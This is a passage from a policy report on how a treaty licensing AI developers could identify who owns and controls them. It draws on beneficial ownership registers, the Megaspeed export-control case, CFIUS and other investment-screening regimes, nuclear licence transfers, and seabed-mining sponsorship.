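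A separate 2024 EU regulation replaces the countries' differing definitions with a single one. It doesn't apply until 10 July 2027, so national laws still governed in late 2026. The regulation sets the threshold at "25 percent or more", while the older directive's guideline was 25 percent plus one share. Four partners with exactly a quarter each fell outside the old guideline, but the new rule covers them. Cairn's four holders at 24 percent would still fall outside it. The European Commission may lower the threshold, normally to 15 percent or less, for kinds of company with a higher risk of money laundering. AI developers are not an obvious candidate, since they pose a different kind of danger.

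The United Kingdom has kept its register free and open to anyone. Since 2016 companies have had to name their "people with significant control", meaning anyone who holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or has significant influence by other means. For years Companies House, the registry, had little power to question what companies filed. A 2023 act gave it that power, and in November 2025 it began a year-long programme of compulsory identity checks. These checks confirm that the person on the register exists. FATF treats this as a separate task from verifying that the person is the beneficial owner, which is much harder.

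The United States has cut back its beneficial ownership reporting. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, which expected around 32 million of them to file. Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but no longer had to name American owners. Under that rule, someone can put a stake in an AI laboratory into a new Delaware shell company without telling the Treasury who owns the shell. New York's filing rule for large frontier developers, which has a 5 percent threshold for private companies, requires far more disclosure.

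Officials narrowed an American ownership rule without a vote in Congress, and they suspended the Affiliates Rule the same way. A treaty could limit this risk by requiring each party to keep its own records of the owners of licensed developers, separate from any general company register.

### How well registers work

In FATF's mutual evaluations, only 9 percent of countries met the requirement to prevent the misuse of companies and trusts effectively, the lowest figure for any outcome it measures. Fewer than half had laws that complied or largely complied with Recommendation 24. Both figures predate the stricter rules, so countries fell short of a standard that was easier to meet. Later evaluations may show some improvement.

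FATF attributes this to many countries failing to collect the information or check it properly, either when a company forms or later. Britain's experience supports this explanation. Global Witness, a campaign group, analysed the open British register in 2018 and found about 4,000 recorded owners under two years old and more than 300,000 companies that declared no beneficial owner. Some of those declarations may have been correct, as Cairn's would be, and the entries for infants were probably a mixture of typing errors and family arrangements. Still, a closed register could have contained the same errors without outsiders noticing, which is the best practical argument for public access.

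Some owners also arrange their companies to avoid the test. FATF reports that corporate service providers have marketed companies without shares as a way to defeat beneficial ownership disclosure. Some companies can switch between having shares and not having them. When a company has no shares, the regulator has to look at who can appoint the people in charge, as with an *Anstalt*.

These failures are better evidence about registers of millions of companies than about licensing. An AI regulator with thirty licensed developers could interview all of their owners, which Companies House could not do for every company on its register. Companies that have not applied for a licence would be harder to deal with, because the regulator would have to look for them in the same general registers as everyone else.

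### Megaspeed

Even tidy company records can leave questions open, as the case of Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, shows. American officials are investigating whether Nvidia chips that Megaspeed bought reached China in breach of US export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the authorities had disclosed no charges against the company when they confirmed the investigation on 16 November 2026.

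Megaspeed's recorded ownership is simple. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* traces the company to 2015, when it was 7Road International, a subsidiary of a Shenzhen video game developer. In March 2023 Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, bought the business, which then took its present name. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, became managing director. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, became the owner.

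Singapore's records show that Swiftdata holds all 10 million Megaspeed shares, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Tan Yong Pong is the sole director of both companies, and Thairath reports that he owns Swiftdata. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address, it found an interior design firm whose co-founder said he had never heard of either company. The design firm and Swiftdata share a company secretary, so a service provider may have entered the address carelessly.

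Megaspeed's assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities grew from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion. Nearly all the growth therefore came from money Megaspeed owed to others, and its creditors had far more at stake than its shareholder. The auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion, which means that the accounts fairly present the company's finances but does not cover who directs it.

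The main doubt about control concerns Alice Huang, who left the board in November 2023. Mint's report of the joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments describes her as chief executive when American officials interviewed her during an inspection in June 2025. Megaspeed says that she officially left the company that August, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. In May 2026 Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet against Nvidia's shares, published claims by Megaspeed employees that she still ran the company. In October 2025 US Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Commerce Department to investigate "suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties to U.S chip companies", in a letter quoted in his office's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025). His office called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

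Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says the investigation looked into several companies, including Megaspeed "and its controllers", over possible false declarations in buying servers. Police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations, but gave her a stern warning after assessing that she had provided inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

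Megaspeed says inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found "no evidence of any violations concerning the illicit transfer of chips". In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. Malaysia's prime minister also said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the trade ministry was still looking into whether Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had re-exported any chips.

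If Tan owns Swiftdata, he owns all of Megaspeed indirectly, and FATF's ownership step ends with him. A bank with no doubts about him could stop there. It would examine the chief executive's role only if it went on to consider control by other means, and the explanation might be innocent, since companies often have chief executives who own no shares. The register would look the same whether the shareholder was an owner who hired the chief executive or a nominee who held the shares on her instructions. A warning about inaccurate statements does not settle the question either.

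Other public records show a connection that the shareholdings don't. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) reports that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is Alibaba. Malaysian records showed the pledge still in place in November 2026. Culper alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Neither company answered the newspaper's questions about their relationship. A pledge protects a creditor if the other side defaults, so it is weak evidence of control on its own, but an investigator can use it to identify whose contracts to request.

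On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four Megaspeed subsidiaries to the Entity List. The Department cited a "significant risk" that they are or may become involved in diverting chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. The Department did not have to settle who controlled Megaspeed, because it could list each company by name. Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, the listing covered only the named companies and did not extend to Megaspeed's wholly owned Australian subsidiary.

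### People instead of corporate groups

The main limitation of FATF's standard for a licensing treaty is that it identifies only the people who own or control a company. If everything works, the files on Tarn Research and Tarn Compute both list the woman behind the trust, and a regulator who can search by person finds both companies. The search would also find her hotel chain, so the treaty needs a separate rule for deciding which of her companies count as one developer.

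The standard works worst for a group with no dominant owner. Suppose Tarn Holdings were a listed company with a million small shareholders. Its subsidiaries would have no beneficial owner, so Tarn Research and Tarn Compute might each record their own chief executive instead. The two entries would make the companies look unrelated, although the same parent owned both. FATF's rules even let banks skip the search for individual owners when the customer is a listed company with adequate disclosure, or a majority-owned subsidiary of one. That is sensible for a bank worried about hidden criminals, but a licensing authority needs to know who the subsidiary's parent is.

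FATF's guidance lists the companies between the owner and the business as details that "may be useful" to record, not as necessary ones. The British register goes slightly further, because a company can record the British company that controls it, and a reader can follow the chain upwards from there. A treaty should require a record of the whole chain, from the beneficial owners down to every company that trains models, employs the researchers or holds the chips.

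Beneficial ownership rules also fit state-owned laboratories poorly. No individual owns them, so the search for a beneficial owner ends with a manager or a minister, and treating the minister as the controller would raise the same problem that the English courts faced. A treaty would do better to record the state body that holds the shares and the officials who can appoint the managers. FATF's approach to foundations is a good model because it covers the people who can choose the board, direct the money or veto the board's decisions.

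FATF's phrase "owns or controls" also covers people who own a large stake but have little control. A retired co-founder with 30 percent of the shares and no votes is a beneficial owner at the ownership step. The licence application should name her because the regulator may want to know who profits, but her stake shouldn't cause the developer and other companies she owns to be treated as one entity.

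Unlike most registries, a licensing authority can withhold something the company wants. It could refuse a licence until the company provided the names of the people behind every stake of 5 percent or more, declarations from any nominees, the names of the parties to any trust, and its contracts with its largest lenders. For a company with accounts like Megaspeed's, the lenders' contracts would probably be the place to start.

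## Control in investment screening and nuclear licensing

Governments screen foreign investment to keep sensitive companies and their technology away from buyers they distrust. Screening officials read shareholder agreements for signs of control, much as merger authorities do, but they also check what an investor is allowed to see. An AI regulator would worry about both control and access, because a rival could copy Wick's training methods without controlling Wick.

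### How CFIUS defines control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of American government agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews transactions that could give a foreign person control of an American business. The President can block a deal or order the buyer to sell.

*§ 800.208 Control* defines control as a power to decide important matters affecting a company, "whether or not exercised" (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as of August 2026). The power can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, proxies, a special share, contracts, a formal or informal arrangement to act in concert, or any other means. The regulation lists ten matters that count as important and allows for similar ones. The examples in the table's second column are invented.

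| Matter on the CFIUS list | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Selling, pledging or otherwise transferring principal assets, including intangible ones | Selling the weights of its best model |
| Reorganising, merging or dissolving the company | Merging with a rival laboratory |
| Closing, moving or substantially altering research and production facilities | Moving training to a data centre abroad |
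| Major spending, new shares or debt, dividends, the operating budget | Paying for a large training run |
| Choosing new lines of business | Opening a military division |
| Signing, ending or breaking significant contracts | Cancelling a cloud contract |
| Policies on non-public technical information | Deciding who may copy the weights |
| Appointing or dismissing senior managers | Replacing the chief executive |
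| Appointing or dismissing staff with access to sensitive technology | Hiring the head of model security |
| Amending the company's constitution on any of these matters | Giving one investor a say over the budget |

The definition refers to deciding matters, but in the official examples the power to block decisions can be enough. A foreign company with 9 percent of the shares and vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives, has control. So does a foreign fund with 7 percent and the right to terminate significant contracts. In another example, an American owns half of the votes and five unrelated foreigners own a tenth each, so the five together can only produce a tie. They still control the company if they financed their purchase together and vote as a block, but not if they have no arrangement among them.

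Some investor rights don't confer control on their own. These include the right to block a sale of substantially all the company's assets, a voluntary bankruptcy, contracts with the majority investors, or guarantees of those investors' debts. They also include the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution and the right to block changes to the existing rights of the investor's own class of shares. The Committee judges any other protection case by case. EU merger law has a longer list, which includes a veto over a capital increase. Under the American text, issuing shares counts as an important matter, so an investor who could block Wick's next funding round would have to persuade the Committee that this right didn't confer control.

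Several people can control one company at once under this definition. The regulation gives the example of a partnership in which a general partner holds 2 percent and two limited partners hold 49 percent each. If the general partner decides everything, it alone has control. If each limited partner can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control. CFIUS can handle this by reviewing each foreign controller separately. A licensing treaty that treated every controller as an affiliate would make each partner responsible for the other partners' separate companies. It would also repeat the problem of the charity with a safety veto.

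### Access without control

CFIUS can also review a smaller investment if the company is sensitive and the investor gets more than shares. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require at least one of the following:

- access to material technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, observer rights, or the right to nominate a director;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about sensitive technology, personal data or critical infrastructure.

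There is no minimum stake, and the official examples include investors with 4 percent. A right to be consulted or to give advice counts as "involvement" even if the investor never uses it.

The weak point is the definition of a sensitive company. A company can qualify by developing a "critical technology", which mostly means something on an existing export-control or weapons list, so an AI model doesn't count just because it is powerful. A company can also qualify by holding certain kinds of personal data on more than a million people. The developer of a popular chatbot might qualify this way, because people tell chatbots about their health.

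Access to technical information triggers a review only if the information concerns critical infrastructure or is necessary to make a critical technology. If Wick were sensitive only because of its users' data, a foreign investor could read its training code without triggering a review, although a board observer's seat would still trigger one. A treaty that borrowed this test should therefore name weights, training code, and unpublished methods as protected information.

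CFIUS rules cover two manoeuvres relevant to an AI regulator. If an investor with 10 percent of a company and no special rights later gains the right to appoint its chief executive and chief technical officer, CFIUS can review the change even though the investor has bought no more shares. The regulations also cover arrangements designed to evade review. In one example, a foreign company gives money to an American, who informally agrees to buy a business on its behalf. The purchase by Tarn's lawyer works the same way. The CFIUS rule covers it even without a written agreement, but officials still have to trace the money.

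### A 9 percent stake, term by term

Suppose a foreign fund, Fenn, wants a 9 percent stake in Wick, an American developer with some technology on the critical list. They negotiate a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main conditions of an investment before lawyers draft the contracts. Each row below shows the effect of one set of terms on the same 9 percent stake.

| What Fenn gets with its 9% | Result under the CFIUS rules |
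|---|---|
| Shares, financial results and the right to avoid dilution | Outside both tiers, if Fenn stays passive |
| A notice that a development milestone is complete, without technical details | Outside both tiers |
| A veto over bankruptcy or a sale of substantially all of Wick's assets | Outside both tiers |
| A seat as a board observer | Reviewable without control |
| Access to unpublished code needed to build the listed technology | Reviewable without control |
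| The right to be consulted before Wick releases the listed technology | Reviewable without control |
| A veto over issuing new shares | Case by case, possibly control |
| The right to end Wick's main cloud contract | Control |
| A veto over dismissing the chief executive | Control |

Fenn's observer learns a good deal about Wick but has no part in its decisions, so the seat is not a reason for a treaty to treat Fenn and Wick as one developer. The treaty should still require Wick to disclose the seat, since Fenn might hold another at a rival.

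Fenn's nationality also changes the result. Investors from a few countries that CFIUS has approved can avoid review in the middle three rows if they meet ownership and conduct tests, but not in the control rows. If Fenn invested through an independent fund, it might avoid review even with a seat on the fund's advisory board. In an eCFR example, such an investor has no say over the fund's decisions and no access, board rights or involvement at the company, so the investment falls outside the lower tier.

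### Britain, the European Union and China

Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* lists three triggers under the UK's National Security and Investment Act of 2021: a holding that passes 25, 50 or 75 percent of the shares or votes, voting rights that can pass or block any class of resolution, and the ability to materially influence a company's policy. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, a buyer who meets either of the first two must notify the government before completing the deal. A buyer who gains only material influence does not have to notify, but the government can call the deal in for review. The act also covers internal reorganisations that leave the ultimate owner unchanged, and it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

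For an AI agreement, the most useful feature of the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is that it covers assets, including valuable information and techniques. The government can review a transaction that lets someone use such assets or direct their use. If a developer transferred its model weights to a start-up with different shareholders, the government could examine the transfer even though no ownership test linked the two companies. However, the parties don't have to notify the government of asset transactions, so officials would first have to find out about the transfer.

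Akin's *UK expands NSIA mandatory regime to cover water sector* reports that in March 2026 the UK government confirmed revisions to its investment screening rules, including a narrower AI category for compulsory notification. BCLP's *UK investment screening*, written after the summer, says major amendments are still to come and that a new prime minister has moved the screening unit out of the Cabinet Office.

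The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), adopted in June 2026, requires every member state to screen foreign investment. It applies from 17 January 2028, and until then an older regulation and national laws govern. It covers investments that enable "effective participation in the management or control" of a company in the EU, but not purely financial holdings. Under its preamble, decisive influence qualifies, and a weaker ability to materially affect a company's commercial policy might too. That ability can come from leverage in a supply relationship, so a foreign cloud provider that took a small stake in its customer could fall within the rule.

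The new EU FDI Screening Regulation also covers a foreign investor who buys through a subsidiary inside the EU. It requires authorisation before a foreign investor acquires covered participation in a company that researches or develops AI, although Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* notes that this applies only to AI systems meeting specified criteria. The requirement does not apply to a foreign company that builds a new laboratory in the EU. That omission is tolerable if the worry is losing an existing company, but a licensing agreement has to cover new laboratories too.

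When no human owner can be found, for instance because the investor is a listed company, the EU text fills a gap in FATF's rules by treating the highest identifiable company, entity or trust in the chain as the beneficial owner. Tarn Research and Tarn Compute would then both record Tarn Holdings, whereas under FATF's method they might record two unrelated chief executives.

China's measures on the security review of foreign investment, in force since January 2021, cover important information technology, internet services and key technologies, among other fields. A foreign investor must report a deal in these fields if it would gain "actual control". An investor with at least half of the equity has actual control. An investor with less has it if its votes can have a major effect on board or shareholder resolutions, or if some other arrangement gives it a major effect on the company's decisions,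 personnel, finances or technology. This last test resembles the CFIUS list, but the measures don't list vetoes that an investor can hold without gaining control, so investors have less guidance when drafting their terms.

### American money going abroad

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*, which took effect in January 2025, regulates American investment abroad rather than foreign investment in the United States. It requires Americans to notify the government of some transactions involving "covered foreign persons" and prohibits others. The rule is aimed at China, including Hong Kong and Macau. For AI, the main prohibition applies to transactions with companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while transactions with developers of models above 10^23 operations generally require notification.

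The US outbound investment rule sets a slightly lower ownership threshold for treating a company as Chinese than for treating it as American-controlled. A company counts as Chinese, wherever it is registered, if Chinese persons together hold at least 50 percent of its votes, its equity or the voting power of its board. American investors must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making prohibited investments, and control for this purpose generally starts above 50 percent. A joint laboratory owned half by an American company and half by a Chinese one would therefore count as Chinese but not as American-controlled.

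Under a further test, a holding company that does no AI work still counts if it has a stake in, a board seat at, or contractual power over the management of a Chinese developer, and more than half of its revenue, income or spending is attributable to such developers. This covers the offshore parent of a variable interest entity. Congress wrote an outbound investment programme into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury about 15 months to write new regulations, so these definitions may change in 2027.

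The regimes would treat the same small stake quite differently.

| Regime | Main test | Does 9% with a veto over dismissing the chief executive count? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Power to decide important matters | Yes, as control | In force |
| UK act | Passing 25, 50 or 75%; power over resolutions; material influence | No duty to notify, but the government may call the deal in | In force, with a narrower AI category to come |
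| EU regulation | Effective participation in management or control | Probably, if the veto affects commercial policy | Adopted; applies from January 2028 |
| China's measures | Half of the equity, or major influence over the company | Probably, through influence over personnel | In force since January 2021 |
| US outbound rule | At least 50% in Chinese hands, among other tests | No, on the ownership test | In force, with new regulations due in 2027 |

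### Nuclear licences

Unlike screening laws, nuclear law protects a permanent licence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from licensing a reactor if it knew or had reason to believe that an alien, a foreign corporation or a foreign government owned, controlled or dominated the applicant. This bar could end a project. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) recounts how a consortium gave up its plan for more reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after the American partner left and only the French company EDF remained as applicant.

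Congress loosened the rule in July 2024. *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), puts the change into regulation by listing India and 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. Turkey, also a member, is not listed because one of its government bodies was under American sanctions when the law passed. The regulation took effect on 7 July 2026, according to the Federal Register. Applicants with owners from the 37 listed countries can now obtain a reactor licence if the NRC finds that issuing it would not be "inimical" to defence, security, or public health and safety. The full bar still applies to production facilities, such as plants that reprocess spent fuel.

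The exception covers an applicant owned by a corporation "incorporated in" a listed country. Read literally, that condition would admit a Luxembourg shell company whose money and orders came from elsewhere, and the NRC would have to use its separate security finding to stop it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rule does not specify how the NRC will evaluate ownership structures with investors from outside the listed countries. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* supports the change but points out that the NRC has never published a method for the security finding. The guidance on ownership and control exists only as drafts from 2016.

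The more useful model is a different section of the same act, which applies once the NRC has granted a licence. A licensee may not transfer control of the licence, directly or indirectly, unless the NRC has the full facts and consents in writing. Suppose Tarn Research held such a licence and a buyer took over Tarn Holdings. Tarn Research would still hold the licence, but control of it would have moved two levels up, so the buyer would need the NRC's consent before the takeover. The requirement applies to domestic buyers too.

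A consent rule for AI would cover a licensed developer changing hands, but not a developer splitting into several companies. Nuclear law has less need to address splitting, because a reactor is one large installation on one site, and a sister company can't quietly build a second. In AI, a sister company such as Tarn Compute could rent chips and begin training within weeks, so the consent rule would need to be paired with one that treats the corporate group as one developer.

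### From one deal to a continuing licence

Screening usually starts with a transaction. If a founder had built Wick herself and never sold a share, CFIUS would have had nothing to review. Control can also shift without a new deal, as when a developer runs short of money and its lender starts choosing its managers. Under the EU regulation, if a deal needed authorisation and the investor didn't seek it, authorities must be able to examine it for at least 24 months after completion. A licence lasts longer than that, and its holder should have to report a change in who makes the decisions even without a transaction.

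Except in Britain, these regimes also cover only foreign investors, which makes little sense among treaty parties. Fenn would be a domestic investor in one state and a foreign one in all the others, and the state that sponsors Wick might be the one with no power to examine Wick's founder. But the core of the CFIUS definition doesn't mention nationality, so a treaty could shorten that definition's list of important matters to the decisions that govern training and the handling of weights, and apply it to everyone.

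Agencies can use broad control tests because they let nearly every transaction proceed. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the British government received 1,324 notifications in 2025/26, issued nine final orders, prohibited one acquisition and let 98.9 percent of transactions proceed without intervention. Like the material influence test in merger law, a test this broad would do far more damage if a treaty used it to automatically treat separate developers as one.

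Officials' discretion also leaves the next investor with little guidance. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that the government must publish notice of a final order but need not publish information about an acquisition before making that order. Outsiders therefore learn little about which small stakes officials considered influential but cleared. CFIUS's worked examples are more helpful, and a treaty could attach similar ones to its definition so that regulators in every member country start from the same cases.

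Courts play a limited role in investment screening. American law bars judicial review of the President's decision to block a deal, although in *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned buyer was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond. China's foreign investment law makes security review decisions final. Buyers can challenge British decisions in court, but Mondaq's *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime* describes a challenge to an order to sell 80.2 percent of a semiconductor company, in which the judge found a procedural flaw and let the order stand. The EU regulation guarantees a judicial remedy in every member state.

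Judges have good reasons to defer on national security, because the evidence may be secret and the judgement is partly political. But whether Tarn controls Wick is mostly a question about contracts and votes, which courts routinely decide. A treaty could allow full appeals on who counts as the developer while giving regulators more discretion over whether the developer is safe enough to license.

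The EU regulation is the closest example of several states applying one control test, and it shows how hard that is. Member states can set their own voting thresholds, and A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* expects substantial differences to remain. States will share a secure database of outcomes, and other governments and the Commission can comment on a deal. The host state must consider their comments and explain any disagreement, but it makes the decision. That may be acceptable for foreign investment, where the host usually bears most of the risk of a bad decision. But if a state wrongly found that Tarn and Wick were separate developers, and so gave each a full allowance of computing power, every other party to the treaty would bear the risk. That is a strong reason to let those parties appeal the finding.

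## Treaty rules that tie a company to a state

A right to appeal a finding about who counts as a developer is useful only if the treaty has settled which state makes the finding. In the Tarn example, four states have a plausible claim to make it: Alder, where Tarn Holdings is registered; Birch, where the scientists and the group's senior managers work; Cedar, where Tarn Compute rents its chips; and Dorn, where the woman who controls the group lives.

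If the treaty left the choice of regulator open, Tarn could apply to the most lenient one or get a separate computing power allowance from each of several regulators.

Existing treaties mostly rely on four links between a company and a state.

| Link | Tarn's state | What Tarn must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Alder | Register a new holding company, which takes days |
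| Headquarters | Birch | Move its senior managers, or persuade a regulator that they work elsewhere |
| Effective control | Dorn, if control means the person at the top | Transfer real control to someone from another state |
| Sponsorship | Whichever state agrees to vouch for Tarn | Find another willing state |

Sponsorship, unlike the other three tests, requires the state's consent. A treaty therefore has to combine it with at least one of the others, or a developer could pick any friendly government as its sponsor.

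### Nationality by incorporation

The leading judgment on the nationality of companies relies on incorporation. Barcelona Traction was a holding company, formed in Toronto in 1911, whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain at the International Court of Justice, arguing that Belgians owned about 88 percent of the shares. In 1970 the Court rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1. It held that the right to take up a company's case against another state belongs to the state under whose law the company is incorporated and where it has its registered office. That state was Canada, which had stopped pursuing the matter years earlier.

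The Court worried that shares in large companies are widely scattered and often change hands. If every shareholder's state could sue, governments would bring competing claims over the same injury. That reasoning also counts against letting shareholders' nationality decide which state licenses an AI developer, at least for a listed company.

But the Court was deciding which state may protect a company, while a licensing treaty has to decide which state must supervise one. Companies want protection but often want to avoid supervision, so a rule that lets a company choose its state by filing paperwork is much safer for assigning protection than for assigning supervision.

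Barcelona Traction also had real ties to Canada, so the Court didn't have to deal with a company that had no real ties to its state of incorporation. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed such companies in draft articles of 2006. Under its exception, another state replaces the state of incorporation if that other state's nationals control the company, the company does no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in the other state. The exception would not apply to Tarn Holdings, because its managers are in Birch and its controller is in Dorn. Tarn would remain tied to Alder even if it had only a mailing address there. An AI treaty that borrowed the exception should drop the requirement that management and financial control be in the same state.

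### How the seabed regime licenses companies

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority, which grants contracts to explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Under Article 153, a private company can apply only if it is sponsored by a state that is party to the convention and either has that state's nationality or is "effectively controlled" by that state or its nationals.

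An annex to the convention covers companies with ties to several states. If a consortium includes companies from three parties, all three must sponsor it. If a company has the nationality of one party but another party or its nationals effectively control it, both parties must sponsor it. Sponsorship must last as long as the contract. Under the Authority's exploration rules, a state that ends its sponsorship must give notice, normally of no more than six months, and the company loses its contract if it can't find a new sponsor in that time.

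Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, sponsored one of the first private applicants. It worried that a mining accident could cost more than it could pay, and proposed that the Authority ask for a legal opinion on how much a sponsor owes. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, gave its opinion in February 2011.

The Chamber found that a sponsoring state must use due diligence to make its company comply. It has to pass laws, supervise the company and enforce the rules, and a contract with the company is not enough. If the state has taken reasonable measures and the company causes damage anyway, the state isn't liable. The state also has duties of its own, including to take precautions against environmental harm and to make sure victims can seek compensation in its courts.

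The Chamber acknowledged that nobody pays for the damage if the sponsoring state was diligent and the company can't pay, and it suggested a trust fund to fill this gap. The gap would be worse for AI if a corporate group applied for a licence through a subsidiary with few assets. A treaty could make the ultimate parent guarantee the licence holder's debts, which the sponsoring state can't easily arrange if the parent is registered elsewhere.

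Nauru had also hoped that poorer states might have lighter obligations, but the Chamber mostly rejected this. It reasoned that companies from rich states would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". The likely result, it said, would be sponsoring states "of convenience", a term that echoes the flags of convenience used in shipping.

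Giving every state the same duties removes one reason for a developer to choose one state over another, but states still differ in their ability to carry out those duties. A government with no engineers who understand large training runs could pass a well-written law and never notice a breach. An AI treaty would do better to let a state sponsor a developer only if the state can supervise it, perhaps by requiring the state to employ or share a minimum number of qualified inspectors.

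### Regulatory or economic control

The convention doesn't define "effectively controlled", and the Authority's members disagree about its meaning. Some read it as regulatory control, which a state has over a company that is registered there and subject to its laws. Others read it as economic control, which belongs to whoever owns the company or directs its business.

In practice the Authority has generally accepted a certificate from the state where the applicant is registered. In 2013 it gave a contract to UK Seabed Resources, a subsidiary of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, with Britain as the only sponsor. The United States isn't a party to the convention, so it couldn't have been a second sponsor. Lockheed sold the company to a Norwegian firm in 2023, and Britain remained its only sponsor, although Norway is a party.

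The wording supports reading "effective control" as economic control. Article 153 lists nationality and effective control as alternatives, and a state can always regulate companies that have its nationality. If control meant only regulation, the second alternative would add very little, and the annex's two-sponsor rule would almost never apply.

The practical case for regulatory control is stronger than critics tend to allow. The test gives a definite answer on the day of the application, and share trades can't change it. It also avoids giving a second state a veto over a project it dislikes. Canada, for example, has supported a moratorium on deep-sea mining since 2023, so a rule that required Canadian sponsorship for every subsidiary of a Canadian miner would amount to a ban on those subsidiaries.

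An applicant sponsored by a developed state must hand over part of the area it has surveyed, or offer an equivalent, and the International Seabed Authority reserves those areas for its own mining arm and for developing states. A company can get a reserved area if a developing state sponsors it and developing states effectively control it. If effective control means regulatory control, a wholly owned subsidiary of a Canadian company qualifies once it registers in Nauru. An AI treaty that gave developing countries an extra allowance of computing power would attract the same kind of subsidiary unless it based eligibility on economic control.

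States have also raised the definition in talks on the rules for commercial mining. The Authority's Council ended its July 2025 session without adopting those rules.

### The Metals Company

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm listed on Nasdaq, has used the regime's openness more than anyone else, through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Nauru Ocean Resources has held an exploration contract since 2011, and Tonga Offshore Mining has held one since 2012. The Metals Company bought the Tongan business in 2020 from the failed Canadian miner Nautilus, and Tonga remained the sponsor.

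The company wanted to start commercial mining, which it couldn't do without the missing rules. In March 2025 it announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead. In April President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits, and days later the company's American subsidiary applied for one under a 1980 law. The area in the application overlapped with the areas that the company's subsidiaries explore under contracts with the Authority.

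The 1980 law is open to "United States citizens", which it defines to include any company organised under American law and any foreign company in which an American citizen or company has the controlling interest. A Canadian parent could therefore qualify by forming a subsidiary in the United States, much as it had in Nauru.

The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state may authorise mining there outside the convention. In July 2025 the Council asked its legal and technical commission to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations. Nauru and Tonga kept their ties with the company and updated their sponsorship agreements that summer. In January 2026 the US permitting agency changed its rules to let companies apply for exploration and commercial recovery together. The American subsidiary then filed a combined application for about 65,000 square kilometres, more than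 twice the commercial area it had first requested.

The episode matters for an AI agreement because the convention's sanction, loss of the contract, does little to deter a group that can get permission elsewhere. The group's contracts bind two subsidiaries, but a third made the application. If an AI agreement defined the covered developer as the whole corporate group, a subsidiary's conduct in a similar case would put the group's existing licences at risk. That would still not stop a developer willing to give up every licence and move to a state outside the agreement.

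### Flags and airlines

Shipping shows that a treaty can require a link to a state without ensuring a strong one. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies, but doesn't define the link. It also requires that state to control the ship effectively. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the world's largest registers, mostly for owners based elsewhere. A 1986 UN treaty would have required some local ownership or crew, but too few states joined for it to take effect.

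In the *M/V Saiga* case of 1999, Guinea argued that it didn't have to recognise an oil tanker's Saint Vincent nationality because the ship had no genuine link with Saint Vincent. The law of the sea tribunal held that the genuine link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and doesn't give other states grounds to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor supervision can report it to the flag state, which must investigate.

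Shipping has partly made up for this by letting port officials inspect any ship, whatever its flag, and detain it if it is unsafe. For AI, the equivalent of the port state is the state that hosts the data centre. Cedar could inspect Tarn Compute's chips without deciding which state should sponsor Tarn.

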